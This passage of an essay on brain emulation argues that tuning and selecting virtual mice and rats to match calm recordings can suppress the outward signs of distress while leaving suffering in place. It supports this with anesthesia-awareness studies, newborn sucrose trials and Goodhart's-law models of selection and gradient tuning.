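Software often ends a run before any person looks at it. In *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), which used the same 842 clips, a virtual rat has to copy a recorded rat's movements. The run stops if the virtual rat's body is more than 10 centimeters from the recorded position or more than 60 degrees from the recorded orientation, if its overall pose differs too much from the recorded one, or if the simulator produces an undefined number. In a separate walking task, the run stops when the rat has "fallen", meaning its torso is less than 3 centimeters off the ground or tilts by more than 60 degrees.

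A rat that bolted from its recorded path or rolled over and writhed would soon break one of the rules, even though none of them is specifically about distress. A hunched rat might not, at least while the recorded rat stayed nearby. Zhang and colleagues explain that they use similar rules to avoid wasting training on states the animal can't recover from. The rules also affect what the controller learns, because a run earns no more reward once it stops. If a run ends as soon as the writhing starts, the log will contain very little writhing to examine later.

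### What staff, funders and reviewers prefer

People make the remaining choices, and most of them would rather show a calm animal. Mineault describes how some people were uneasy when hobbyists used the newly released fly wiring to play video games and control a robot. One Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. A mouse that squealed on video would presumably upset many more people. If a team has two versions with almost the same error, it has an obvious reason to show its funders the quiet one, and a reviewer who sees the louder one may take the squealing as proof that the model is broken.

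Bradley and Saad make the stronger claim that the company has no incentive to prevent suffering as such, only "the appearance that Emma is suffering". They see this as one problem with relying on the company to protect Emma by watching for brain states that accompany pain in humans and preventing them. Another is that a half-built emulation may be in states that no human brain has ever been in, so neuroscientists wouldn't know which ones hurt.

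This is plausible when the people applying the pressure see only behavior, but it seems too strong as a general claim, even within Bradley and Saad's story. OpenMind finds that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so it would profit from at least some states that feel good. Other developers would want distress to be visible. A laboratory that tests painkillers, for example, needs a mouse that reacts to a pinch. There is also less evidence for this kind of selection than for the automatic kinds, because no funder or reviewer has yet had the chance to reject an emulation that looks distressed.

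### Why "least distress" is slightly too strong

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is somewhat too strong, because squared error penalizes too little distress as well as too much. If the recorded mice squealed twice an hour, a silent emulation is also wrong. Silence scores best only when the recordings contain no squeals, and even then an emulation that squeals occasionally but is otherwise accurate can score better overall than a silent one that walks in circles.

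The effort penalties, the stopping rules and a preference for calm demonstrations don't correct themselves in this way. It is safer to conclude that the emulations builders keep will usually show less distress than the ones they discard, and often no more than the recorded animals did. This doesn't establish that the kept emulations suffer less, because a change can reduce the expression of distress without affecting its cause.

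### When better fitting removes the cause

A modeler could accept all this and see nothing wrong with it. The real mouse was not in pain in its empty cage. If the emulated mouse is in pain in the same cage, the emulation must differ from the real mouse in some way, and that difference is an error. For example, the heat sensors in a virtual paw might be stuck at their maximum, sending the brain a constant burning signal. When the team fixes the fault, the signal and the thrashing stop. The error falls because the emulated mouse is suffering less, so the penalty on thrashing has helped it.

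This is a good reply, and some of the evidence supports it. In the fly-vision models of Lappalainen and colleagues, versions with lower error tended to be more realistic inside. Bradley and Saad's worry about confusion and impairment also supports it, because a better fit should make an emulation less confused. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could predispose people to mental disorders or create new ones. If so, an emulation's welfare is one more reason to fit it well.

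The reply succeeds when the team has identified a particular fault, corrected it and little else, and seen the distress stop as a result. It is weaker when an algorithm has changed thousands of parameters at once and nobody knows which change mattered. As with the crawling worms, several circuits may fit the same behavior, so the algorithm may quiet the mouse without finding the correct circuit.

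The worm-brained fly of *The digital sphinx* shows how badly the reply can fail. The researchers connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random and never adjusted the worm's synapses. They trained only a separate network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though the fitting hadn't improved its brain at all. Similarly, if a team emulating a mouse lets its algorithm adjust only the last stage before the muscles, the thrashing may disappear while the pain circuits keep working as before.

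Sometimes, also, the distress isn't an error. An accurately emulated mouse would have a crude body and perhaps no smells or cage mates. The virtual rat of Zhang and colleagues has contact forces only between its extremities and the ground, so it wouldn't feel its own paw on its face when it groomed. A real mouse in that condition might well be distressed. An emulation that was distressed for the same reason would be a faithful copy, and fitting it to recordings of a comfortable mouse would make it less faithful. To help this mouse, the team would have to improve its body and cage.

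### When the recordings include distress

Another reply is that calm recordings are a problem, but the team could also record mice that are injured or frightened and put the emulation through the same conditions. An emulation that stayed calm when the real mouse squealed would then have a large error, so the fitting process, which had selected against distress, would select for showing it at the right times.

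Linssen and Koene stress that their tests measure how closely a copy matches the original, and that nobody should treat the results as scores to improve. If a person has dyslexia, their emulation should have it too. *KinTwin* (2025) applies a similar idea to movement. Its virtual body imitates both able-bodied people and people with impaired movement, and the training rewards it for reproducing the impairment. A project that followed this example would treat a limp after an injury as something to copy.

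However, adding a few recordings of distress may not be enough. Suppose a team has 95 minutes of calm recordings without a squeal and 5 minutes of tail pinches, during which the mouse squealed 10 times a minute. One emulation never squeals. Another squeals correctly during the pinches but also squeals 3 times a minute when nothing is wrong. If every minute counts equally, the average squared errors are

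$$E_{\text{silent}}=0.05\times10^2=5,\qquad E_{\text{squealing}}=0.95\times3^2=8.55$$

and the team keeps the emulation that can't squeal. If it gives the calm and pinch conditions equal weight, the errors become 50 and 4.5, and the other emulation wins easily.

The reply succeeds if the distress recordings have enough weight and cover the situations that matter. An emulated mouse fitted to recordings of tail pinches may squeal at a pinch and still show no sign of a chronic pain that nobody recorded. The team would also have to relax its effort penalties and stopping rules, since the mouse can't learn to flee from a cat if the software ends every run in which it strays 10 centimeters. It should keep some distress recordings for testing, because a squeal that the emulation was trained to produce isn't independent evidence.

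The main drawback of fitting an emulation to data from injured mice is ethical, because the team has to simulate the injury in each candidate, perhaps thousands of times. If emulations can suffer, the team would be causing pain on a large scale to make sure the final emulation can express it.

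## How outward calm can leave suffering in place

Fitting can make a virtual mouse quieter by changing almost any part of the pathway from its paw to its voice, and whether the mouse is better off depends on which part changed. Researchers have interrupted this pathway at several points in living animals, and doctors sometimes interrupt it in people. Some of the results give reason to doubt judgments of pain based on outward behavior.

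### From a hot paw to a squeal

When a mouse steps on something hot, nerve endings in its paw send injury signals to the spinal cord. Cells in the cord can pull the paw away without help from the brain, even after an injury has cut the cord off from the brain. A jerking paw is therefore weak evidence that an animal feels pain.

Other cells in the cord pass the signals up to the brain, where they take several routes. The somatosensory cortex mainly registers where the injury is and how strong the stimulus was. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the halves meet, have more to do with how unpleasant the pain is. Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) explain in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* that damage can separate these two aspects of pain. Damage to one part of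 the amygdala can leave a painful stimulus detectable but no longer unpleasant. Impairing the somatosensory cortex makes the pain harder to locate and describe, but no less aversive.

Crying out, freezing and fleeing depend on regions further down. The periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain, receives signals from the amygdala and cingulate cortex and helps to organize these behaviors. Cells lower in the brainstem drive the larynx, breathing muscles and face, and cells in the spinal cord drive the limbs.

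Corder and colleagues tested the amygdala's role in this. They used miniature head-mounted microscopes to watch neurons in the amygdalas of nine mice while pricking the animals' paws or applying very hot or cold water to them. About 24 percent of the active neurons responded to painful stimuli, and when these neurons responded more strongly, the mice reacted more strongly too. In other mice, the researchers used a drug to silence the neurons that a pinprick had activated. These mice pulled their paws away as readily as before, but they tended to the paw less and tried to escape less often. They also visited the painfully hot and cold ends of a track more often and stayed there longer.

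This looks more like relief than paralysis, because the mice could still move, behaved normally in a test of anxiety and still liked sugar water. But escape and avoidance are also behaviors, so the silencing could have removed the urge to act on the pain while leaving some of the pain in place.

Experiments on rats separate reactions from relief more clearly. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which researchers activated opioid receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats with nerve injuries. The rats reacted to touch and heat just as before, but they came to prefer the place where they had received the treatment, presumably because they had felt better there. When researchers blocked opioids in the same region, a non-opioid painkiller still stopped the rats from overreacting to touch, but they no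 longer preferred the place where they had received it. The blocker may have removed only the pleasure of relief, not the relief itself. Even so, anyone watching only the rats' reactions would have misjudged both treatments.

An emulation has parameters at every stage of this route, so fitting could act on any of them.

| What fitting changes | What an observer sees | Likely effect on the pain |
|---|---|---|
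| Sensors in the paw fire less | Fewer signs of every kind, including reflexes | Less pain from that paw |
| Amygdala or cingulate circuits respond less | Less escape and less tending of the paw, same reflexes | Less unpleasant |
| The midbrain sends less to the voice and limbs | Fewer cries and less flight, same reflexes | Little or no change |
| Motor neurons or muscles respond less | Less movement of every kind | No change |

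A weaker response in the amygdala and a weaker output from the midbrain affect a mouse's behavior in much the same way, but only the first is likely to help the mouse. The midbrain can also damp injury signals coming up from the body. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes a pathway from the amygdala to the periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain, that suppresses pain in an emergency so that an injured animal can deal with the danger first. An algorithm that turned down the whole region could therefore quiet the mouse's squeals while making its pain worse.

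### Patients who could not move

Anesthetists routinely block the last stage of this route with muscle relaxants, which stop nerves from making muscles contract. These drugs don't relieve pain or cause unconsciousness, so the anesthetist has to give other drugs for that. The Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics uses the example of suxamethonium, a common relaxant. If a surgeon cut your skin after giving you only suxamethonium, you would feel the cut fully while lying still.

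In the 1970s, the anesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique, which lets some of these patients answer questions. Before giving the relaxant, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. The rest of the body goes limp, but that hand can still move, so someone can ask the patient to squeeze.

For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders's team tested whether 260 anesthetized adults at six sites would squeeze a hand on command soon after the anesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6 percent) did, and five of those squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients the researchers questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

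In 2023, Lennertz and colleagues published a similar study of adults aged 18 to 40. Of the 338 who completed it, 37 (11 percent) responded. The rate was 13 percent among women and 6 percent among men. The researchers also read out a nonsense statement to check whether patients were answering the words or merely moving. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. This suggests that many, but probably not all, of the squeezes were real answers.

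These rates are well below the median of 37 percent in the older studies that Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) reviewed. The rate evidently depends a good deal on how the anesthetist works. In both newer studies, patients who received anesthetic right up to the insertion of the tube were less likely to respond. Extra muscle relaxant would also have made patients quieter, without making them less aware.

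Without the cuff, staff would have had trouble identifying these patients. In the 2017 study, half of the responders showed signs of bodily stress, compared with 2.4 percent of the others, so checking for those signs would have helped but still left half of the responders undetected. Monitors that estimate depth of anesthesia were less useful. After intubation, responders averaged 52 and the others 43, but the standard deviation was 16 in each group, so the scores overlapped too much to identify individual patients.

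There is some reason to doubt that most responders are in serious distress. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients in these studies don't move the free hand spontaneously, as someone trying to alert the staff would. That may mean they are fairly comfortable, or that the drugs leave them able to answer but not to move unprompted. Five of the twelve responders in the 2017 study did report pain when asked. An emulation might likewise be able to signal distress but not do so until asked.

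Asking about an experience afterwards cannot replace asking while it is happening. *General Anesthesia* explains that patients rarely remember periods of awareness, so interviews after surgery miss most of them. A team that restarted an emulation from a saved state after every test would have the same problem, because the restarted emulation would not remember the test.

People can also be unresponsive without any muscle relaxant and still have experiences. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. They also woke and interviewed 37 sleeping men. Most of the men had been having experiences of some kind. The mind had generated these experiences itself, much as in dreams, so they aren't evidence of hidden pain.

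### Sugar before a heel prick

Doctors agree that a muscle relaxant doesn't relieve pain, but they still disagree about whether sugar water relieves newborns' pain or only makes it less visible. An emulation team would probably face the same kind of disagreement.

Hospitals often put a little sugar water on a baby's tongue before using a needle, because babies who get it cry and grimace less. Cochrane's *Does giving newborns sugar water during needle procedures reduce their pain*, a 2026 review of 29 trials with 2,764 newborns, concludes that sugar probably reduces pain when a needle goes into a vein. But newborns can't describe their pain, so the trials relied on pain scores, which are based mostly on the baby's face, cries and movements, and often also on heart rate and oxygen levels.

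In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues randomly assigned 59 newborns at a London hospital to receive half a milliliter of sugar solution or plain water two minutes before a heel prick they needed anyway. Neither the staff nor the parents knew which one each baby had received. The researchers filmed the babies' faces, recorded the brain's response to the prick through electrodes on the scalp, and measured the spinal reflex that pulls the leg away. They had usable brain recordings from 44 babies.

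The sugar changed the babies' behavior. Their average pain score was 5.8, compared with 8.5 for the babies given water, and 7 of the 20 babies given sugar didn't change their facial expression at all, compared with none of the 24 given water. But the brain's response was about the same, averaging 0.10 with sugar and 0.08 with water on the researchers' scale, and the leg reflex didn't differ significantly either. Slater and colleagues concluded that sugar might not be an effective painkiller, and that doctors shouldn't take a lower pain score to mean less pain.

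The trial's main weakness is its small size. According to HealthDay's *Sucrose May Not Be Effective Analgesic in Newborns*, a commentary in the same journal calculated that the trial had only a one in three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on the brain. The published averages and their margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.05 in the brain's response, which is more than half of the response in the water group, to a rise of about 0.09. The trial therefore provides good evidence that sugar quiets babies, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect on the brain's response.

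In the commentary, critics also argued that the brain measurement covered too small an area for too short a time, as Practical Ethics reports. Pérez Gaxiola and Cuello García (2010), in *El uso de sacarosa oral durante procedimientos menores en neonatos*, called the electrode reading a surrogate and held that crying and behavior are what matter to patients and parents. That seems right for parents, but it is less clear for the baby. If the baby cries less but hurts as much as before, the treatment has helped the adults in the room but not the baby.

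Other studies, reviewed by Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019) in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, have conflicting results. Two that measured blood flow or blood volume in the brain found no sign that sugar reduced the response to pain, although the babies were calmer. Another found that glucose weakened or blocked the response, and a fourth, which used scalp electrodes, found a smaller response with sugar. The reviewers give more weight to the 2010 trial because it separated the response to pain from the response to a harmless stimulus. They think sugar probably reduces distressed behavior without changing how the brain processes the injury. Slater also worked on the 2010 trial, so their assessment of it isn't independent.

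Rioualen, Durier and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Pain Response of Newborn Infants to Venepuncture*, compared sugar with breastfeeding as pain relief in 102 babies. Facial signs of pain appeared in 27 percent of the sugar group and 47 percent of the breastfed group, but the brain responses were similar. A team choosing a treatment by the babies' faces would have picked sugar, with no evidence that it reduced the brain response more. Across both groups, babies who showed no facial signs had about a third of the brain response of those who did, so the babies' faces were somewhat informative about their brain responses, even though they were a poor guide to which treatment was better.

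Researchers also haven't fully established what the electrode signal means. In *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues found 55 studies that used such recordings, but they say the measure's reliability, validity and interpretation still need to be established. They warn that researchers may discard more recordings from babies who move a lot, because movement spoils the signal. That would be an accidental form of run selection, since the babies who struggle most could be missing from the results.

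Gursul and colleagues report that local anesthetic reduces the signal, so the signal can fall when less injury information reaches the brain. But sugar might work at a later stage, by making the same injury less unpleasant. The rats with opioids in the cingulate cortex reacted to touch and heat as before but still seemed to feel better. Likewise, an unchanged brain response to a heel prick doesn't rule out some relief. An emulation team relying on an internal marker would have to show that the marker tracks how bad the pain is, not merely that an injury has occurred.

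### Crying without sadness

Expression itself can also be faulty. Some people with multiple sclerosis, motor neuron disease or damage from a stroke burst into tears when they aren't sad, or cry far more than they have reason to, which neurologists call pathological crying. Someone may start sobbing at a mildly touching advertisement, be unable to stop, and explain through the tears that nothing is wrong. The usual explanation is that the disease has damaged pathways that normally restrain the brainstem's crying circuits, so those circuits start too easily.

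Certain antidepressants can reduce these episodes, as can a combination of the drugs dextromethorphan and quinidine. Often the patient had little sadness to relieve, and the main benefit is that they no longer break down in front of other people. In these cases, a doctor who went only by the tears would overestimate how much sadness the treatment had relieved.

A badly fitted mouse emulation could have a similar fault. If the parameters of its midbrain were wrong, it might squeal and thrash in its empty cage while its pain circuits were nearly silent. Fitting that stopped the squealing would then do no harm and would make the emulation more accurate. So neither the thrashing of the early versions nor the quiet of the final one proves whether the mouse is suffering. A doctor can ask patients with pathological crying how they feel, and has good reason to, because some of them are also depressed.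 The team can't ask a mouse, so they would have to check whether its pain circuits were active while it squealed.

### Would a faithful copy keep the link?

In all of these cases, a drug, a disease or an experimenter interfered with a nervous system, whereas the builders of an emulation want to reproduce a normal one. A healthy mouse's brain makes it squeal when it is in pain, and a faithful emulation would work the same way. The cells that produce the squeal also have other jobs, since the muscles of the larynx help control breathing and mice use their voices to communicate. If fitting weakened those cells enough to stop the squeals, it would disrupt other behavior and raise the error. On this view, fitting is unlikely to break the link between feeling and expression, so an emulation that is accurate and quiet is probably comfortable.

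The need to match recorded behavior is probably the best reason for optimism about emulations. It largely protects the last stage of the route from distress to behavior, because a team can't paralyze its virtual mouse and also match recordings of a real mouse walking around. It protects the middle of the route much less. The scan shows that cells in the amygdala connect to cells in the midbrain, but not how strongly. Recordings of calm mice add little, because the connections that carry distress are barely active in a calm mouse. If the emulation is calm too, almost any strength for those connections will match the recordings equally well.

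If a fault leaves the emulation in pain, the recordings do affect these connections, but often in the wrong way. Suppose a stuck sensor sends out a constant signal of 1. The signal reaches the pain circuit through a connection of strength $w_1=3$, and the pain circuit drives the voice through a connection of strength $w_2=1$. The mouse squeals at a rate of $3\times1=3$, whereas the real mouse was silent, so the error is $E=(w_1w_2)^2$. For gradient-based tuning, the slopes are

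$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}=2w_1w_2^2=6,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}=2w_1^2w_2=18$$

The connection to the voice, $w_2$, therefore weakens three times as fast as $w_1$ at first. If the steps are small, $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays at 8, so as the squealing approaches zero, $w_2$ approaches 0 and $w_1$ approaches $\sqrt8\approx2.83$. By the time the squeals are gone, activity in the pain circuit has fallen by only 6 percent.

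If the starting strengths had been swapped, the same tuning would have silenced the pain circuit and left the connection to the voice almost intact. The recordings and the final error are the same in both cases, so whether the mouse gets relief depends on the builders' initial guess. A real emulation has far more connections, and the team could find and fix the stuck sensor instead. But the team couldn't learn from the error score that it needed to look for one.

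Recordings of mice squealing at a pinch would help, but they wouldn't determine what happens between the pinch and the squeal, because a strong pain response with a weak connection to the voice can produce the same sound as a weak response with a strong connection. To determine that, the team needs recordings of the neural activity in between, made while the animal is in pain and free to react.

Corder and colleagues collected data of this kind, and even in living mice the link was fairly loose. The correlation between the share of pain neurons that responded and the force of the escape was 0.54 in normal mice and 0.33 in mice with nerve injuries, so a link measured in healthy animals may not hold for animals in chronic pain. The team would also need to know what each connection does. Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory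 and aversive-affective components*, attribute the sensory and the unpleasant sides of pain to different inputs to the amygdala, and fitting could alter one without the other. Silencing the same pathway in the living animal and in the emulation, then comparing the effects, would be better evidence than recordings alone.

The more that faithful methods replace fitted values with measured ones, the better they would protect the link. If a future scan could show the strength of every synapse and the receptors on every cell, an algorithm would have much less room to quiet the mouse by weakening its connections.

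However, making an emulation more faithful wouldn't make its expressions a more reliable sign of suffering than the original's. Gursul and colleagues note that some babies have a clear brain response to pain without any change in their faces, and a perfect emulation of such a baby would keep a still face too. Earlier, cruder versions may also have suffered in ways the finished emulation doesn't, and making the final version faithful wouldn't help them.

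Even an accurate brain emulation may have a body that can't express what the brain is doing. If engineers connected an accurate mouse brain to its body through a few hand-picked neurons, as Eon did with its fly, and left out the neurons that produce squeals and flight, the mouse would walk and groom normally however much pain it was in. It would be much like a patient given a muscle relaxant without a cuff.

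## How much of the calm is reduced suffering

Suppose a team runs 1,000 versions of its virtual mouse, each with slightly different parameters, and keeps the 100 that squeal least. Those 100 squeal about a third as much as the typical version. With a simple model, the team can estimate how much of the drop comes from reduced suffering and how much from lower expression gain, meaning less squealing for the same suffering. The answer also depends on whether the team selected quiet mice from existing versions or tuned one mouse until it was quiet.

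### Suffering times gain

Expressed distress can be written as a product:

$$E=S\times g$$

Here $E$ is expressed distress (in earlier formulas the letter stood for an error score), $S$ is how much the emulation suffers during a run, and $g$ is its expression gain. Halving either one halves the squealing. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with:

$$e=s+k$$

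where $e=\ln E$, $s=\ln S$ and $k=\ln g$.

This crude model assumes that suffering comes in amounts, that squealing rises in proportion to it, and that a mouse never squeals without suffering. Patients with pathological crying show that the last assumption can fail. Nobody has measured how much suffering or gain varies across the runs of any emulation, so the numbers below are made up to show how the answer depends on the inputs.

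### Keeping the calmest tenth

Suppose that $s$ and $k$ vary independently from run to run and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. A run one standard deviation above average in $s$ then has about 35 percent more suffering than the typical run, and a run one standard deviation above average in $k$ has about 82 percent more gain.

When a run is unusually quiet, either factor could be responsible, but the one that varies more is the likelier explanation. With normal distributions, the split follows the variances (the squares of the standard deviations), so the share of the drop in $e$ that comes from reduced suffering is

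$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(s)}{\operatorname{var}(s)+\operatorname{var}(k)}=\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.36}=20\%$$

The standard deviation of $e$ is $\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.67$. The lowest tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so if the team keeps the calmest 10 percent of runs, the average $e$ falls by about 1.18. Typical expression, in this case squealing, therefore falls to $\exp(-1.18)$, or about 31 percent of its former level. ("Typical" means the value at the average logarithm.) Suffering accounts for a fifth of the drop in $e$, about 0.24, so typical suffering falls only to 79 percent of its former level, while the typical gain falls to 39 percent.

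Individual runs differ a good deal from that average. About one in five of the kept mice suffers more than the typical mouse did before selection. If you took two runs at random, the quieter one would be suffering more about 35 percent of the time.

Stricter selection reduces suffering further, but slowly. If the team keeps only the calmest of its 1,000 mice, it can expect expressed distress to be about 11 percent of its old level and suffering about 65 percent.

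The formula for the share applies to any goal that people pursue through a noisy measure of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they say that the effort spent on improving the measure is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. For the mouse team, the goal is low suffering, the measure is low expression, and the noise is variation in the gain.

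This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as an indicator once it is used as a target. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen and call the mildest "regressional": selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They consider this unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

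It is also the easiest kind to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying the drop in $e$ by 20 percent before calling it relief. But the team has to know the two variances to do this, and it can't observe suffering directly.

### Pinning down the gain

The team can do better by learning about the path from the pain circuit to the voice. Suppose it has recordings of neural activity along that path from living mice, and uses them to discard every version with an implausible gain before anyone looks at how much the mice squeal. Suppose this cuts the standard deviation of $k$ from 0.6 to 0.1. The share then becomes

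$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.01}=90\%$$

If the team again keeps the calmest tenth, typical expression falls to about 57 percent of its former level and suffering to about 61 percent. Relative to where they started, these mice squeal more than the kept mice in the first example but suffer less, so they are better off even though they seem less calm.

To argue that a faithful emulation keeps the link between feeling and expression is to claim that $\operatorname{var}(k)$ is small. If it is, calm is good evidence of reduced suffering, though not perfect evidence about a particular mouse, because the quieter of two random runs would still be suffering more about 10 percent of the time.

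The share also depends on how much suffering varies between versions. If every version suffers almost equally, perhaps because they all have the same stuck sensor, then $\operatorname{var}(s)$ and the share are both close to zero, however well the team knows the gain.

### When the mice that suffer most are also the quietest

So far we have assumed that suffering and gain vary independently, but there are good reasons to think they might not. A parameter that makes neurons more excitable everywhere would increase both activity in the pain circuit and output to the voice, so suffering and gain would rise together. But severe pain can make a mouse hunch and stop moving, in which case the versions that suffer most would have the lowest gain.

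Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when a goal and the error in its measure are correlated. For normal distributions the share becomes

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

where, for the mice, $a=\operatorname{var}(s)$, $b=\operatorname{var}(k)$ and $c$ is the covariance of $s$ and $k$, which is their correlation times the two standard deviations. The table gives the results for the calmest 10 percent of runs, with suffering's standard deviation always 0.3.

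| Standard deviation of gain | Correlation | Share credited to suffering | Typical expression afterwards | Typical suffering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.5 | 29% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 31% | 79% |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | −18% | 46% | 115% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 57% | 61% |

At a correlation of −0.5, keeping the calmest runs leaves average suffering unchanged. At correlations below −0.5, the kept mice suffer more than average, even though they squeal less than half as much.

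The turning point comes where the correlation equals minus the standard deviation of suffering divided by that of the gain, which is $-0.3/0.6$ in the first four rows. If suffering varies more than the gain does, the turning point is below −1, which is impossible for a correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, so in their result for normal distributions the goal always keeps improving as selection gets stricter, which they call "benign" Goodhart. The mice with the poorly known gain don't meet that assumption. Before a team relies on the benign result, it needs some reason to believe that its mice differ more in how much they suffer than in how readily they show it.

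### What a squeal still indicates after run selection

In this model, squealing is still a usable sign of suffering after run selection, as long as the team selects on expressed distress alone. Keeping a mouse doesn't change how much it suffers, and the team chose only by how much each mouse squealed. So among mice that squeal twice a minute, average suffering is the same after selection as before. If the team had a chart of average suffering for each rate of squealing, made from all 1,000 runs, it could still use the chart for the 100 it kept.

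The correlation between $s$ and $e$ falls from about 0.45 across all the runs to about 0.20 among the calmest tenth. The kept mice all squeal at similar rates, so differences in squealing explain less of the differences in suffering. A team that examined only the kept runs might conclude that squealing had little to do with suffering even before selection, while a team that had already measured the correlation of 0.45 might trust squealing too much when comparing one kept mouse with another.

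El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how this correlation changes as people keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly, so they consider this a very weak version of Goodhart's law.

Biologists have an equation that makes the difference between run selection and tuning precise. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it in a form that, for suffering, becomes

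$$\Delta\bar s=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta s)$$

where $w$ is a candidate's relative fitness, meaning how much more common it becomes. The first term covers changes in which candidates remain, and the second covers changes within the candidates themselves. When the team keeps a tenth of its mice, $w$ is 10 for each of those and 0 for the rest, and the covariance comes out at the same −0.24 as before. The second term is zero because nobody altered any mouse.

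*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track traits that spread during language model training because they happen to accompany reward. In its worked example, each possible response has a fixed trait score, so again only the covariance matters. Reduced suffering or a low gain could spread through a set of mice in the same way, by accompanying calm. Tuning brings in the second term, and the old chart may then no longer apply.

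### Mice that cannot squeal

Normal distributions make extreme values very rare, but software faults don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose a bad parameter completely cuts the connection to the voice in 5 percent of the versions. These mice are silent whatever they feel, and on average they suffer as much as the rest did at the start. The other 95 percent are as in the first example.

- If the team keeps the calmest 20 percent, typical suffering falls to about 86 percent.
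- If it keeps the calmest 10 percent, half of them are broken, and typical suffering is about 87 percent.
- If it keeps the calmest 5 percent, all of them are broken, and typical suffering is back at 100 percent.

The strictest selection achieves nothing because of the broken mice, even though the team's measure of success looks perfect. Stricter selection would have helped throughout if those mice had not been included.

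Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider a measure that is the sum of a goal and an independent error, and ask what happens to the goal as selection keeps only the most extreme scores. If the error is light-tailed enough, so that huge errors are extremely rare, the goal improves without limit, provided it has no upper limit itself. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal isn't, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the goal ends up no better than it would be without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between measure and goal can even turn negative among the top candidates. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal is only good enough for choosing roughly the top half.

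Manheim and Garrabrant would class the broken mice as "extremal" Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sudden. A team that had studied a few dozen ordinary mice could chart how squealing relates to suffering at ordinary rates, but the chart would be wrong for complete silence.

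A mouse can also be silent because its problem is gone. For example, a sensor that is stuck in some versions might work properly in others. If 5 percent of the mice have a cut connection and another 5 percent have no pain, half of the silent mice are fine. If painless mice are nine times as common as mute ones, nine in ten silent mice are fine. The team should want to know how often each kind of silence occurs, but they can't learn this from the rate of squealing. Other tests can easily distinguish the two. A mouse with a cut connection won't squeal when pinched, and anyone who inspects its parameters can see that the connection is missing, though a weak connection is harder to spot.

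### What changes when the team tunes

Now suppose that the team tunes a single mouse instead of choosing among many. If it uses gradients to reduce squealing, then for a small step the share of the drop in $e$ that comes from suffering is

$$\frac{\nabla s\cdot\nabla e}{|\nabla e|^2}$$

where $\nabla s$ and $\nabla e$ are the lists of slopes for $s$ and $e$.

Take a mouse with two parameters. Raising $x$ by one unit raises $s$ by 0.2, and raising $y$ by one unit raises $k$ by 1, so $e=0.2x+y$. The tuning moves $y$ five times as far as $x$, because its slope is five times as large, and each unit of movement in $y$ has five times the effect. The two advantages multiply. The share is

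$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+1^2}\approx4\%$$

If the team tunes this mouse until it squeals at 31 percent of its former rate, its suffering falls only to about 96 percent of its former level. In the first example, selecting runs reduced squealing by the same amount and lowered suffering to 79 percent.

These two results can come from the same model. Suppose that across the team's list of mice, $x$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 and $y$ has one of 0.6. Multiplying by the slopes gives standard deviations of 0.3 for $s$ and 0.6 for $k$, as in the first example, so reduced suffering accounts for 20 percent of the calm under run selection. Gradient tuning does not depend on how much the parameters vary across the list. Frank explains the difference by writing both methods as slopes multiplied by a "metric", a table that determines how far a slope moves each parameter. For selection, the metric is the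 table of variances and covariances among the candidates. For plain gradient descent, it is constant, as if every parameter varied equally.

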